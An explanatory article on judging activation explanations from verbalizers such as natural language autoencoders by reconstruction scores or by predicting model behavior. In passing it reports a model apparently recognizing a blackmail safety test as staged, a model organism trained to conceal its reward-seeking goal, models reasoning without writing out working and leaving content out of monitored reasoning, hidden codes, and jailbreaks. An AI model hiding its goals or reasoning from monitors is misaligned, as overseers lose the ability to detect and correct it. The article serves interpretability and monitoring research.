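# Testing activation explanations by whether they predict what a model does next

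## Activation explanations and two ways to score them

An activation explanation is a short text in which one language model, the verbalizer, describes the numbers that another language model, the subject model, computes while it processes a piece of writing. Researchers build verbalizers because a subject model's output can leave out things they would like to know, for instance that the model has recognized a safety test as a test, or that its training gave it a particular goal. But a verbalizer can write long, fluent explanations that are wrong, so anyone who means to rely on one needs a way to score it. The two main ways are to check whether another model can rebuild the numbers from the text, and to check whether a reader of the text can predict what the subject model does next.

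### From numbers to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. Each layer of the model then changes the list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. An activation is the list at one layer and one token. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model whose activations are each 4,096 numbers long. The activation at the last token of a question can carry information about the whole question and whatever the model has worked out so far, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

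A verbalizer is possible because activations and embeddings are both lists of numbers, and the lists have the same length if the verbalizer has the same architecture as the subject model. One can therefore write a prompt containing a placeholder token and replace that token's embedding with the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this after multiplying the activation by a fixed constant. In their prompt, they describe the verbalizer as a researcher investigating an activation, put the placeholder between a pair of tags, and ask for four or five snippets of text describing the activation. The verbalizer then produces words one after another, as any language model does. It receives the activation but not the transcript, which is the text that the subject model has read and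 written up to that point.

A verbalizer needs training to describe a mid-layer activation inserted into its prompt in place of an embedding. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a copy of the subject model without this training, it wrote nonsense. The verbalizer does not have to be a copy of the subject model, though. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a small trained adapter that converts one model's activations into embeddings another model can use, so that a Qwen model, for example, can describe activations from Llama.

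Here is what comes out when it works. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 learns, in a simulated setting, that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it, and also that Kyle is having an affair. The testers want to see whether the model will resort to blackmail. In the run that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, it did not, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it took the situation for a test. The verbalizer's text about that run included this:

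> this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me

Much of what verbalizers write is duller. Another excerpt from the blackmail test is "2024-era AI assistant reasoning through tool availability and dataset access".

### Three designs

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor. The verbalizer takes a single activation, usually from a layer somewhat past the middle of the subject model, and writes a few short paragraphs about it without being asked a question. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the original activation from that explanation alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both parts as copies of the subject model and first train them on another Claude model's summaries of text snippets. The main training then uses activations from a large body of mostly ordinary text. It trains the reconstructor to match the original activation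 more closely, and it gives the verbalizer a higher reward for closer matches. The verbalizer is given no correct explanations in this phase, and the objective itself doesn't require the text to be readable or to be about what the activation encodes.

An activation oracle answers questions. It reads one or more activations along with a question in plain English, such as "What is the secret word?", and writes an answer. Its forerunner is LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. There the subject model works under an instruction, for example to act like a pirate, and the verbalizer learns to answer questions about the subject model's tendencies from the activations alone; the model answers come from a language model that has seen the instruction. Anthropic keeps this training data for its activation oracles and adds two more kinds: yes-or-no questions built from existing classification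 tasks, and the exercise of recovering the text that came just before or just after the token in question. (The plumbing also differs a little from an NLA's. The oracle's activations do not replace an embedding; they are additions to the numbers already present at the placeholder tokens, at the oracle's layer 1.)

A Predictive Concept Decoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the subject model's activations at a run of tokens and reduces those at each token to a short list of concepts. In the version Huang and colleagues built, each list has sixteen concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder, itself a language model, receives only those concepts and a question about the subject model, and writes the answer. The encoder does not receive the question, so its choice of concepts cannot depend on it. The two parts first train together to predict how passages of web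 text continue. The decoder then trains on questions and answers about what the subject model assumes about its user. A separate automated procedure gives the concepts readable descriptions, such as "explosives" or "violence".

### Nothing to look the answer up in

When a verbalizer from any of these families makes a claim about the transcript, anyone can quickly check whether it is true by reading the transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case in which the verbalizer attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. This is a confabulation, meaning a fluent but false claim.

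The sentence about a constructed scenario, by contrast, is a claim about the subject model, and there is nothing to check it against. No dictionary pairs activations with their meanings, and, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the model's true belief is unobservable. Asking the model does not solve this, because the worry is that it may not report everything that influences it.

A verbalizer's explanation can also be true of the world but wrong about the model. Anthropic gives the example of a subject model that has picked up various facts about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An activation oracle that receives those facts might make the inference itself and answer "Irish". Checking that answer against the user's actual nationality would not reveal that the subject model never made the inference.

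Researchers partly address this problem with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden goal or behavior. Anthropic tested its activation oracles on a model trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that does whatever it believes a reward model (the model that grades answers during training) will score highly, and conceals that it is doing so. Because researchers already know what these models are hiding, they can check whether the explanations lead to it. But they still don't know which activations carry the goal, at which layer or token. If an explanation doesn't mention the goal, the verbalizer may have missed it, or the goal may not have been in that activation. Researchers also can't run this check on the models that most need auditing, because they don't know beforehand what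 hidden goals those models have, if any.

So we have to test the explanation indirectly, by checking whether it is useful rather than comparing it with the meaning of the activation.

### One request, two tests

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "My neighbor is away and I've lost the key to his shed. How do I get the padlock off?" The model will either comply or refuse. A researcher takes the activation at the last token before the reply and passes it to a verbalizer, which might write, "Request to open a padlock without the key; unclear whether the owner agreed; concern about helping with a break-in."

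For the reconstruction test, the researcher gives this text to the reconstructor, gets back a list of numbers, and measures its distance from the original activation. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The score doesn't depend on the chatbot's reply, so the padlock explanation would score the same whether the chatbot went on to describe bolt cutters or to suggest phoning the neighbor.

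The prediction test uses a simulator, a person or another language model that predicts the subject model's behavior. The simulator reads the explanation and predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and the researcher compares the prediction with what the model did. The scoring does not use the original activation. One correct prediction is weak evidence, since a coin flip would be right half the time. The researcher needs many requests, some that the model refuses and some that it answers, and also needs to know how well the simulator does without any explanation, because it can often guess the outcome from the request alone.

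Two invented explanations show how the tests can disagree. "Informal English, a question about padlocks and sheds, reply about to begin" might get a reconstructor fairly close, if much of the activation encodes topic and format, but it would give a simulator little basis for predicting what the model does next. "The model will refuse" gives the simulator everything it needs but gives the reconstructor almost nothing, not even the subject of the conversation. It is also barely an explanation, because it states what the model will do without giving a reason. A prediction test that rewards such sentences measures the wrong thing, and excluding them takes some care.

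A model's reasons are hard to identify even when nothing gives the answer away. Huang and colleagues found that when their subject model refuses a harmful request, it typically cites the user's safety, while the decoder cites legal liability, and that concepts associated with liability were active. Both explanations imply a refusal, so a simulator that only has to predict "refuse" or "comply" on such requests would do equally well with either, and the researcher wouldn't learn which is right. The prediction test could separate them only if it included requests on which they disagree, such as one for a stunt that endangers only the user and exposes nobody to a lawsuit.

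How to interpret each score also depends on how the verbalizer was trained. An NLA trains on reconstruction, so a good reconstruction score shows that the training worked, and a good prediction score is more independent evidence. For a Predictive Concept Decoder, the reconstruction score tends to be the more independent one, because the decoder already trains on prediction, although at first it predicts web text rather than the subject model's own replies.

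### Why overseers need the right score

Until recently, people overseeing AI systems could learn a lot by reading what the systems write. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier model monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), finds that many of the properties this arrangement depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

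One of those properties is that hard problems force a model to write out its working, but this is becoming less true. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For the models the institute had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures for how often anything similar happens without an instruction. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

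OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down. It also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which sets out the current plans of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

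Verbalizers are one such method, and an overseer who uses them wants to know what the model is about to do and why. A reconstruction score does not directly measure whether a verbalizer provides that information. A verbalizer could support good reconstructions on average over thousands of activations and still be unreliable in the one sentence about the refusal. The prediction score comes much closer to measuring what the overseer needs, which is the main reason to use it.

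It does need a behavior that someone can observe, and the blackmail run shows how this can be a problem. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle. It might have done the same if it had believed the situation was real, in which case the sentence about a constructed scenario makes no difference to the prediction for that run. The sentence might matter in a different run, with the giveaway details removed. If the model held back because it was suspicious, its behavior there should change. A simulator could make that prediction, and a researcher could check it.

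## What a reconstruction score can and cannot show

Researchers who train an NLA get its reconstruction score without extra work, because the training consists mostly of raising it. A high score shows that the text carries information about the activation and that the reconstructor can use it. It does not show whether a person would learn anything true from the same text, and the way NLAs are trained provides little evidence either way.

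### Training the pair

Training begins with a warm start on summaries written by another Claude model, Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut ordinary documents off at random points, record the subject model's activation at the last remaining token, and give Opus the shortened text. They prompt it to list the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting what comes next, and the final feature has to describe how the text ends. In one example, a passage about Korean history breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Opus's summary includes the point that the name of the Joseon dynasty still has to be completed.

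Claude guesses from the text what a model might be computing, without seeing the activation, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness". The verbalizer then learns to write Claude's summary when given the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation when given the summary. The reconstructor is a copy of the subject model that stops at the layer the activation came from, plus a trained linear step that converts its last activation into a guess at the original. At the end of the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically between 0.3 and 0.4.

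The main training does without summaries. Each round goes like this:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation in a batch. The baseline NLA in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses groups of eight and trains for 500 rounds.
2. The reconstructor turns every explanation into numbers, and the training program measures their squared distance from the original activation.
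3. The reconstructor learns by regression. A small change to its weights moves its output for each explanation closer to the right activation.
4. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with the negative of the distance as its reward. Explanations that did better than others for the same activation become more likely.

The verbalizer needs the more roundabout method because it produces words, which can't be adjusted slightly toward the right answer the way numbers can. Training therefore has to try out whole explanations and reinforce the better ones.

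The objective doesn't require readable text, so the two models could settle on gibberish that the reconstructor happens to decode well. In some early runs without a warm start, the text did become garbled while FVE went up. The researchers therefore also subtract a penalty from the verbalizer's reward, which grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from what they were right after the warm start (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two). Together with the warm start, the penalty keeps the explanations in fluent English. It doesn't keep them true, because it depends on how likely the warm-started verbalizer would have been to write a sentence, and that verbalizer may well have been likely to write a false one.

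FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes more training than the last. The Claude NLAs finished training with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

### What the number measures

Call the activation $h$, the explanation $z$, and the reconstructor's output for that explanation $R(z)$. The loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, averaged over many activations and the explanations sampled for them:

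$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The loss means little by itself, because if the activations hardly differ from one another, any guess will be close. FVE therefore compares it with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

Suppose the average squared distance is 0.15, and always guessing the average activation would give 0.50. Then FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70, which means the squared error is 70% lower with the explanations than without them.

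Some studies report cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. NLA training scales all activations to length 1, and if the reconstructions also have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. An error of 0.15 then corresponds to an average cosine of 0.925, which looks much better than 0.70. A cosine should be reported with a baseline, because in the same example a reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always pointed in the average direction would score about 0.71. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the mean cosine between mismatched reconstructions and activations as its baseline.

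FVE also depends on which activations go into the average. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives 0.752 for the NLA that Anthropic's researchers released for Qwen2.5-7B, measured on the NLA's training mix of half chats and half web text. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a post analyzing explanations of 40,000 random tokens from Gemma 3 12B, reports that whole words are easy to reconstruct and that spaces and punctuation are hard. It suggests this is because a model at the token "rhythmic" is probably representing rhythm, whereas a space could come up anywhere. This matters for the padlock test because the last token before a chatbot's reply is often a line break or a formatting marker, so it would be better to measure FVE at that position before reading explanations there.

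### Swapping "refuse" and "comply"

Even a perfect FVE at the right token would leave a gap, and Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can close it. The proof is short. Let $V$ be the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor. Let $\sigma$ be any relabeling, meaning a rule that replaces every possible text with another and never maps two texts to the same one, so that a reverse rule $\sigma^{-1}$ can undo it. Now build a new NLA whose verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes and whose reconstructor applies $\sigma^{-1}$ to everything it reads. For the whole trip from activation to text and back,

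$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The relabeling cancels. Every reconstruction comes out exactly as before, and so does any score that depends only on the reconstructions.

Suppose a verbalizer reliably mentions whether the subject model is about to refuse or comply. Now suppose "refuse" and "comply" are swapped in every explanation, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading it. An FVE of 0.70 stays exactly 0.70. But a simulator that isn't told about the swap now reads "about to comply" whenever the model is about to refuse. If the simulator relied on that word and got 90 of 100 predictions right before the swap, it will now get 10 right.

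Denamganaï's second result generalizes this by showing that a reader's score on the relabeled explanations equals the score of someone who misreads the original explanations in the corresponding way. If the relabeling is chosen at random, the reader learns nothing from the text, and the expected score falls to that of a reader with an unrelated text. So no FVE, however high, guarantees that a reader will do better than chance.

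That statement is about guarantees and does not describe the NLAs that people have trained. Denamganaï notes that the two scores may still correlate in those NLAs. Training is also unlikely to swap "refuse" and "comply" wholesale, because the verbalizer learns ordinary English usage before the warm start and the penalty discourages departures from the warm-started wording. Finding out what real training does to the text requires experiments.

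### Carthage, and a start from false statements

Two researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only the text that Claude supplied for the warm start.

They added the same sentence to every summary for one run: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer put it at the end of every explanation, but it disappeared within the first 100 of roughly 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. They then told Claude to work a love of Carthage into its summaries in a way that would be hard to remove, which produced phrases like "list-completion momentum, like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 rounds 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds 0.6% did. Their explanation is that the verbalizer has only 150 tokens, and praise of Carthage doesn't help the reconstructor tell one activation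 from another.

The next test, in which Claude had to write statements that were related to the passage but false, went worse. For an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. From these statements, the reconstructor reached an FVE of only 0.33 in the warm start, compared with 0.61 from normal summaries. Reinforcement learning then nearly closed the gap. Denamganaï also reports that the NLA that started from false statements finished at 0.68 and the normal one at 0.70, although only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal one's.

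A claim counted as "plausible" if another Claude model judged it true of the passage, since nobody could check whether it was true of Qwen's computation. Training raised the share of plausible claims slightly in the run with the false start, from 0.08% to 0.7%, but lowered it in the normal run, from 21% to 7.6%. So reconstruction training is good at removing text that stays the same from one activation to the next, but not at removing false text that varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor can learn.

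The last paragraph of an explanation seems to be largely why almost entirely false text can reconstruct an activation so well. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that nearly all the Gemma explanations follow one pattern: a sentence on the kind of document, a sentence that quotes and comments on the nearby text, and a sentence about the final token. The warm-start prompt asked for this ending. Removing the first two paragraphs increased the reconstruction error only a little, while removing the last one increased it far more. The researchers who ran the Carthage tests trained another NLA with only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, and it reached 0.67. Even when Claude was told to make everything up, it almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly.

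The rest of the text is also padded. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes NLAs for Qwen3-8B whose verbalizers were trained with a small penalty for each token they wrote. With a very small penalty, explanations used 28% fewer tokens and FVE stayed almost the same. A penalty twice as large shortened them by about 40% and lowered FVE by 0.015.

This is a problem for an overseer, who already knows the last token from the transcript. If most of the reconstruction depends on the sentence about that token, most of the score reflects information the overseer already had. The sentence about a constructed scenario, or about a coming refusal, may contribute very little to the score.

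The false details could also help a reconstructor that learns to infer the topic from them, since Claude's inventions about textiles presumably differ from its inventions about cookery. Nobody has separated this effect from the one in the last paragraph. The experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's researchers used, and the authors recommend repeating them on a larger scale.

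### How many of the claims are false

A bigger model does help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations into claims and check each against the transcript. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims that named someone or something, or that gave a specific detail such as a quotation. The rates were 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The FVE of this NLA was about 0.61, lower than that of the little Qwen NLA that got 7.6% of its claims right. (FVE figures for different subject models aren't strictly comparable, but someone choosing between the two by that number would choose the worse one.)

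Most of the false claims were close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer generated the claim that the text cited "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real source on the subject that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighboring tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore looked for recurring themes in the explanations and put little weight on any single detail.

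They also found that the Claude NLAs' rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while FVE rose. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs with the same recipe for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and had a DeepSeek model check the claims at regular points in training. As FVE rose, so did an index that combines the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing faults. The correlation was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations don't establish that better reconstruction causes more confabulation, because any two measures that drift steadily within a single training run will correlate. They do show that reconstruction training can't be relied on to reduce these problems. It isn't clear why the Claude NLAs stayed flat while these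 got worse, since the models, the judges and the way of counting all differed.

In the four NLAs released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims that the judge could assess were unsupported or contradicted by the transcript. One source text read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The Qwen explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, and a few words later as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are invented, but the source is indeed in the middle of revealing somebody's real name. A false claim that includes this correct information would help a reconstructor.

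Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the squared distance itself. Imagine that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to answer with a single direction, and east and west average out to nothing, so its expected error is the same as if it had no explanation. In general, if $\mu$ is the average of the activations that an explanation leaves open, the lowest expected loss a reconstructor can achieve is

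$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

Information that narrows the possibilities without moving their average earns the verbalizer no reward.

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor the explanation and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. This makes the explanation "east or west" useful, because if the noisy copy lies somewhere between north and east, the reconstructor can tell that the original was east. The table gives the percentage of assessed claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

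| Subject model | Released NLA | Retrained, same recipe | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3 | 72.8 |

On average across the tests, the Flow-NLA explanations were still about as informative to a reader as the ordinary ones, so the improvement didn't come from leaving out useful information. More than 60% of their claims were still unsupported, which is a lot. The authors also caution that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new objective alone. Denamganaï's proof applies to the new method too, because a reconstructor that removes noise can undo a swap of words as easily as one that doesn't.

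All of these rates concern claims about the transcript. Lek and colleagues left out predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation because they can't be checked against the source text. There is therefore no measured rate of confabulation for claims like "the model is about to refuse".

### Finding the activation without explaining it

The swap of "refuse" and "comply" requires a reconstructor that uses the same swapped meanings. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score can mislead even when both models use words in their ordinary senses. In their example, an NLA might describe an activation as a response to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The mention of apologetic words identifies the activation by distinguishing it from others,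 while the remark about bad news characterizes it by describing what it does.

A reconstructor only has to recover the activation. In the limiting case, the apologetic words are enough for that, and deleting the remark about bad news would not change the score. Replacing the remark with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the reconstruction. A false remark would score as well as the true one if it brought the reconstruction equally close to the original activation.

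When Claude Haiku 3.5 is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represents Texas internally and then answers "Austin". Researchers confirmed this by replacing the internal representation of Texas with one of California, after which the model answered "Sacramento". The original representation could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or as "the Lone Star State". In the idealized case where a reconstructor gets Texas and nothing more from each description, the two score equally, but only "the state where Dallas is" shows how the model got from the question to the answer.

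What an activation does and what identifies it are sometimes the same thing. If the model's intention to refuse is in the activation, an explanation that mentions the intention should help rebuild the activation, and training should reward it. Šekrst and Geld concede that characterizing words can move the reconstruction, but they argue that the score depends only on that movement, not on whether the description is true. A different description that led to the same reconstruction would get the same score.

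That answer seems right, but it leaves a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Reconstruction training may well favor true statements about what an activation does, where the activation encodes this strongly, but nobody can tell from the score which statements those are. The experiments in which researchers deleted single claims don't help identify them, because the researchers deleted only claims about the transcript.

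Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports put the identifying and characterizing parts of an explanation in separate fields, so that readers can see which part the score supports. They also want researchers to publish the confabulation rate for checkable claims next to FVE, and to treat it as a lower bound on the error rate for claims that can't be checked. The separate fields look useful, but someone would have to decide where each clause goes, and "concern about helping with a break-in" could go in either. The lower bound is a prudent assumption rather than a result, because claims about what the model is doing might be more reliable than claims about which Korean king the text mentions, since broad themes are more likely to be right than details.

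A prediction test can separate the true explanation from the false one where they imply different behavior, as with the safety and liability explanations of a refusal. For example, a model that is softening bad news should phrase it gently for any reader, while a model that is estimating the reader's social class should change its tone depending on who seems to be asking.

### What speaks for reconstruction

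The main reason to use reconstruction despite these weaknesses is that it needs no labels. To train an activation oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, which limits them to things they have thought of asking. They can train an NLA on any text the subject model can process. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA explanations showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They find it hard to imagine an oracle question that would have revealed this.

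The score also works fairly well for detecting empty text. A verbalizer that wrote "the model is processing language" for every activation would make no false claims, but its FVE would be close to 0. The Carthage runs suggest that training removes such filler quickly.

The verbalizer might also use steganography, hiding information in its punctuation or word order that the reconstructor can decode and a human reader can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting explanations in ways that keep their meaning: shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. FVE dropped only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow over training. Condensing an explanation into two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered FVE substantially, but those changes also remove content. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence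 of steganography in their NLAs, but they expected it to appear eventually under enough training pressure.

This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but it could fail to detect a swap of meanings. If the reconstructor has learned to treat "the model will comply" as a sign of refusal, it may well treat "the model will go along with the request" and the French translation the same way. Detecting such a swap requires a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses the term "co-adapted private code" for wording that works only within the trained pair, and reveals it by swapping in an independent reconstructor.

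Denamganaï ran a test of this kind by giving Qwen's explanations to Gemma's reconstructor and Gemma's explanations to Qwen's. Each reconstructor had to use an explanation to pick out the true account of a conversation. For Qwen's NLA, Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own, which had trained with the verbalizer. But neither was good at telling the true account from close variants, so a difference between them would have been hard to detect. For Gemma's NLA, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's when the accounts appeared in their original wording. So Gemma's reconstructor can use some of what its verbalizer writes better than an outside reconstructor can.

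## Setting up a behavior-prediction test

A prediction test measures simulatability, which is how well someone can predict what a model will do. The word used to have a stricter meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggested that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take its input and parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. A person can do this for a small decision tree but not for a big enough one, which Lipton argued could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the word this way and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect the whole tree. By this definition, no explanation could make a chatbot with billions of parameters simulatable, because nobody could do the arithmetic.

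In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed experiments in which a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, Huang and colleagues note in their work on Predictive Concept Decoders that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When it does, a simulator that predicted the correct answer is scored as wrong.

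Later definitions keep this idea but don't require the simulator to be human. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as simulatable to the extent that an observer, human or machine, can predict its outputs. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard to explanations and defines them as useful if they help a simulator predict how the model behaves on related inputs. Its example is a model that refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" and no others. An explanation that stated this policy would be excellent, even though the policy is silly, because anyone could use it to predict the refusals.

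### Three tests called simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) tests explanations by predicting the activity of individual neurons, units in the network that each produce one number per token. GPT-4 read text snippets on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and wrote a short label for the neuron. Using only that label, GPT-4 then predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of other text. The label's score measured how closely these predictions matched the real activations. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 got labels that scored at least 0.8.

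This tests whether the label describes when the neuron is active, not what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on periods might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might count sentences, and the label "periods" would score equally well either way. Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited these labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They found high error rates even among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained, and when they intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the labeled concept had any effect through them.

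Forward simulation tests behavior by having a simulator predict the model's output on the same input that the explanation is about, as in the padlock test.

Counterfactual simulation uses a changed input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, a person saw an input and the model's output, and had to work out what to change to get a different output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) instead has people predict the output on an edited input, and this is now the usual form. For example, a researcher might change the padlock request so that the neighbor has asked the user to open the shed. If the explanation cites concern about the owner's consent and is correct, the model should now be more likely to help. The sentence "the model will refuse" is much less useful here because it gives the simulator no basis for deciding whether the change matters.

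The two behavioral tests can favor different explanations, so a verbalizer that does best on one may not do best on the other. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), explanations that stayed stable across similar inputs worked best for counterfactual simulation. For forward simulation, explanations that matched the model closely did as well as short ones, and short ones did best when people were under time pressure. Counterfactual simulation is also a harder test for an activation explanation, because the explanation describes one activation from the original input and the edited input produces a different one. A wrong prediction may mean only that the explanation was too specific to apply to the edited input.

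### Which behavior, and how far ahead

The behavior has to be something a researcher can score. Next tokens are the easiest to collect, because any text supplies thousands of them, but many can be predicted from grammar and topic alone. Short answers to questions are easy to score by matching the text. Refusals matter more to an overseer, but a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether a partly helpful reply counts as a refusal, and the judge's mistakes will lower the explanation's score. Actions that an agent takes later, such as sending a blackmail email, matter most but take the longest to collect.

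Behavior can also vary from run to run. Suppose a model refuses a request in 70% of runs. The activation just before the reply is the same every time, so no explanation of it could help a simulator predict individual runs with better than 70% accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such a fragile behavior when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number with a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number, but the result depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. A researcher can run each request several times and ask the simulator for the refusal rate, or have the model always choose its most likely token.

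The activation must come from before the behavior, because once the model has written "I'm sorry, but", a refusal is easy to predict. Huang and colleagues therefore gave the decoder activations only from the prompt in their tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions.

The tester also has to choose how long before the behavior to take the activation. At the last token of the padlock request, the refusal is one step away. When Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the second. Over longer stretches, new information can affect the behavior. An agent's fifth action may depend on a search result that doesn't exist yet when the model computes the activation, and in that case a failed prediction doesn't reflect a flaw in the verbalizer.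 It makes sense to score predictions of the same behavior from several distances, because a drop in the score shows roughly how far ahead the explanations are informative.

### What the simulator sees, and which cases it gets

The simulator makes each prediction twice, once without the explanation and once with it, and everything else it sees should stay the same. Hong and Roth do this with questions about Wikipedia passages in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Their simulator always sees the passage, the original question, the model's answer to it and a new question about the same passage. In the second round it also sees an explanation of the original answer. Any improvement that isn't due to chance must then come from the explanation.

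If the simulator in the padlock test isn't given the request, an explanation scores higher for mentioning padlocks, because models presumably refuse requests about locks more often than requests about soup. But mentioning padlocks doesn't help an overseer who can read the request. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect a language model with the full input to score high on all their prediction tests, so they use these tests only to compare NLAs with one another. A test of whether explanations help an overseer has to include the transcript in both rounds.

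The choice of cases can determine a test's result. For their jailbreak test, Huang and colleagues combined three known attacks with 50 harmful requests and sampled responses until one succeeded, discarding the few combinations that failed ten times. On one attack, which disguises the request as a dream, their decoder identified what the model was about to do in 50% of cases, while every other method scored below 30%. Because the test included only successful attacks, the 50% is a detection rate. An overseer also needs to know how often the decoder would report harmful instructions when the model was about to refuse, which this test can't measure.

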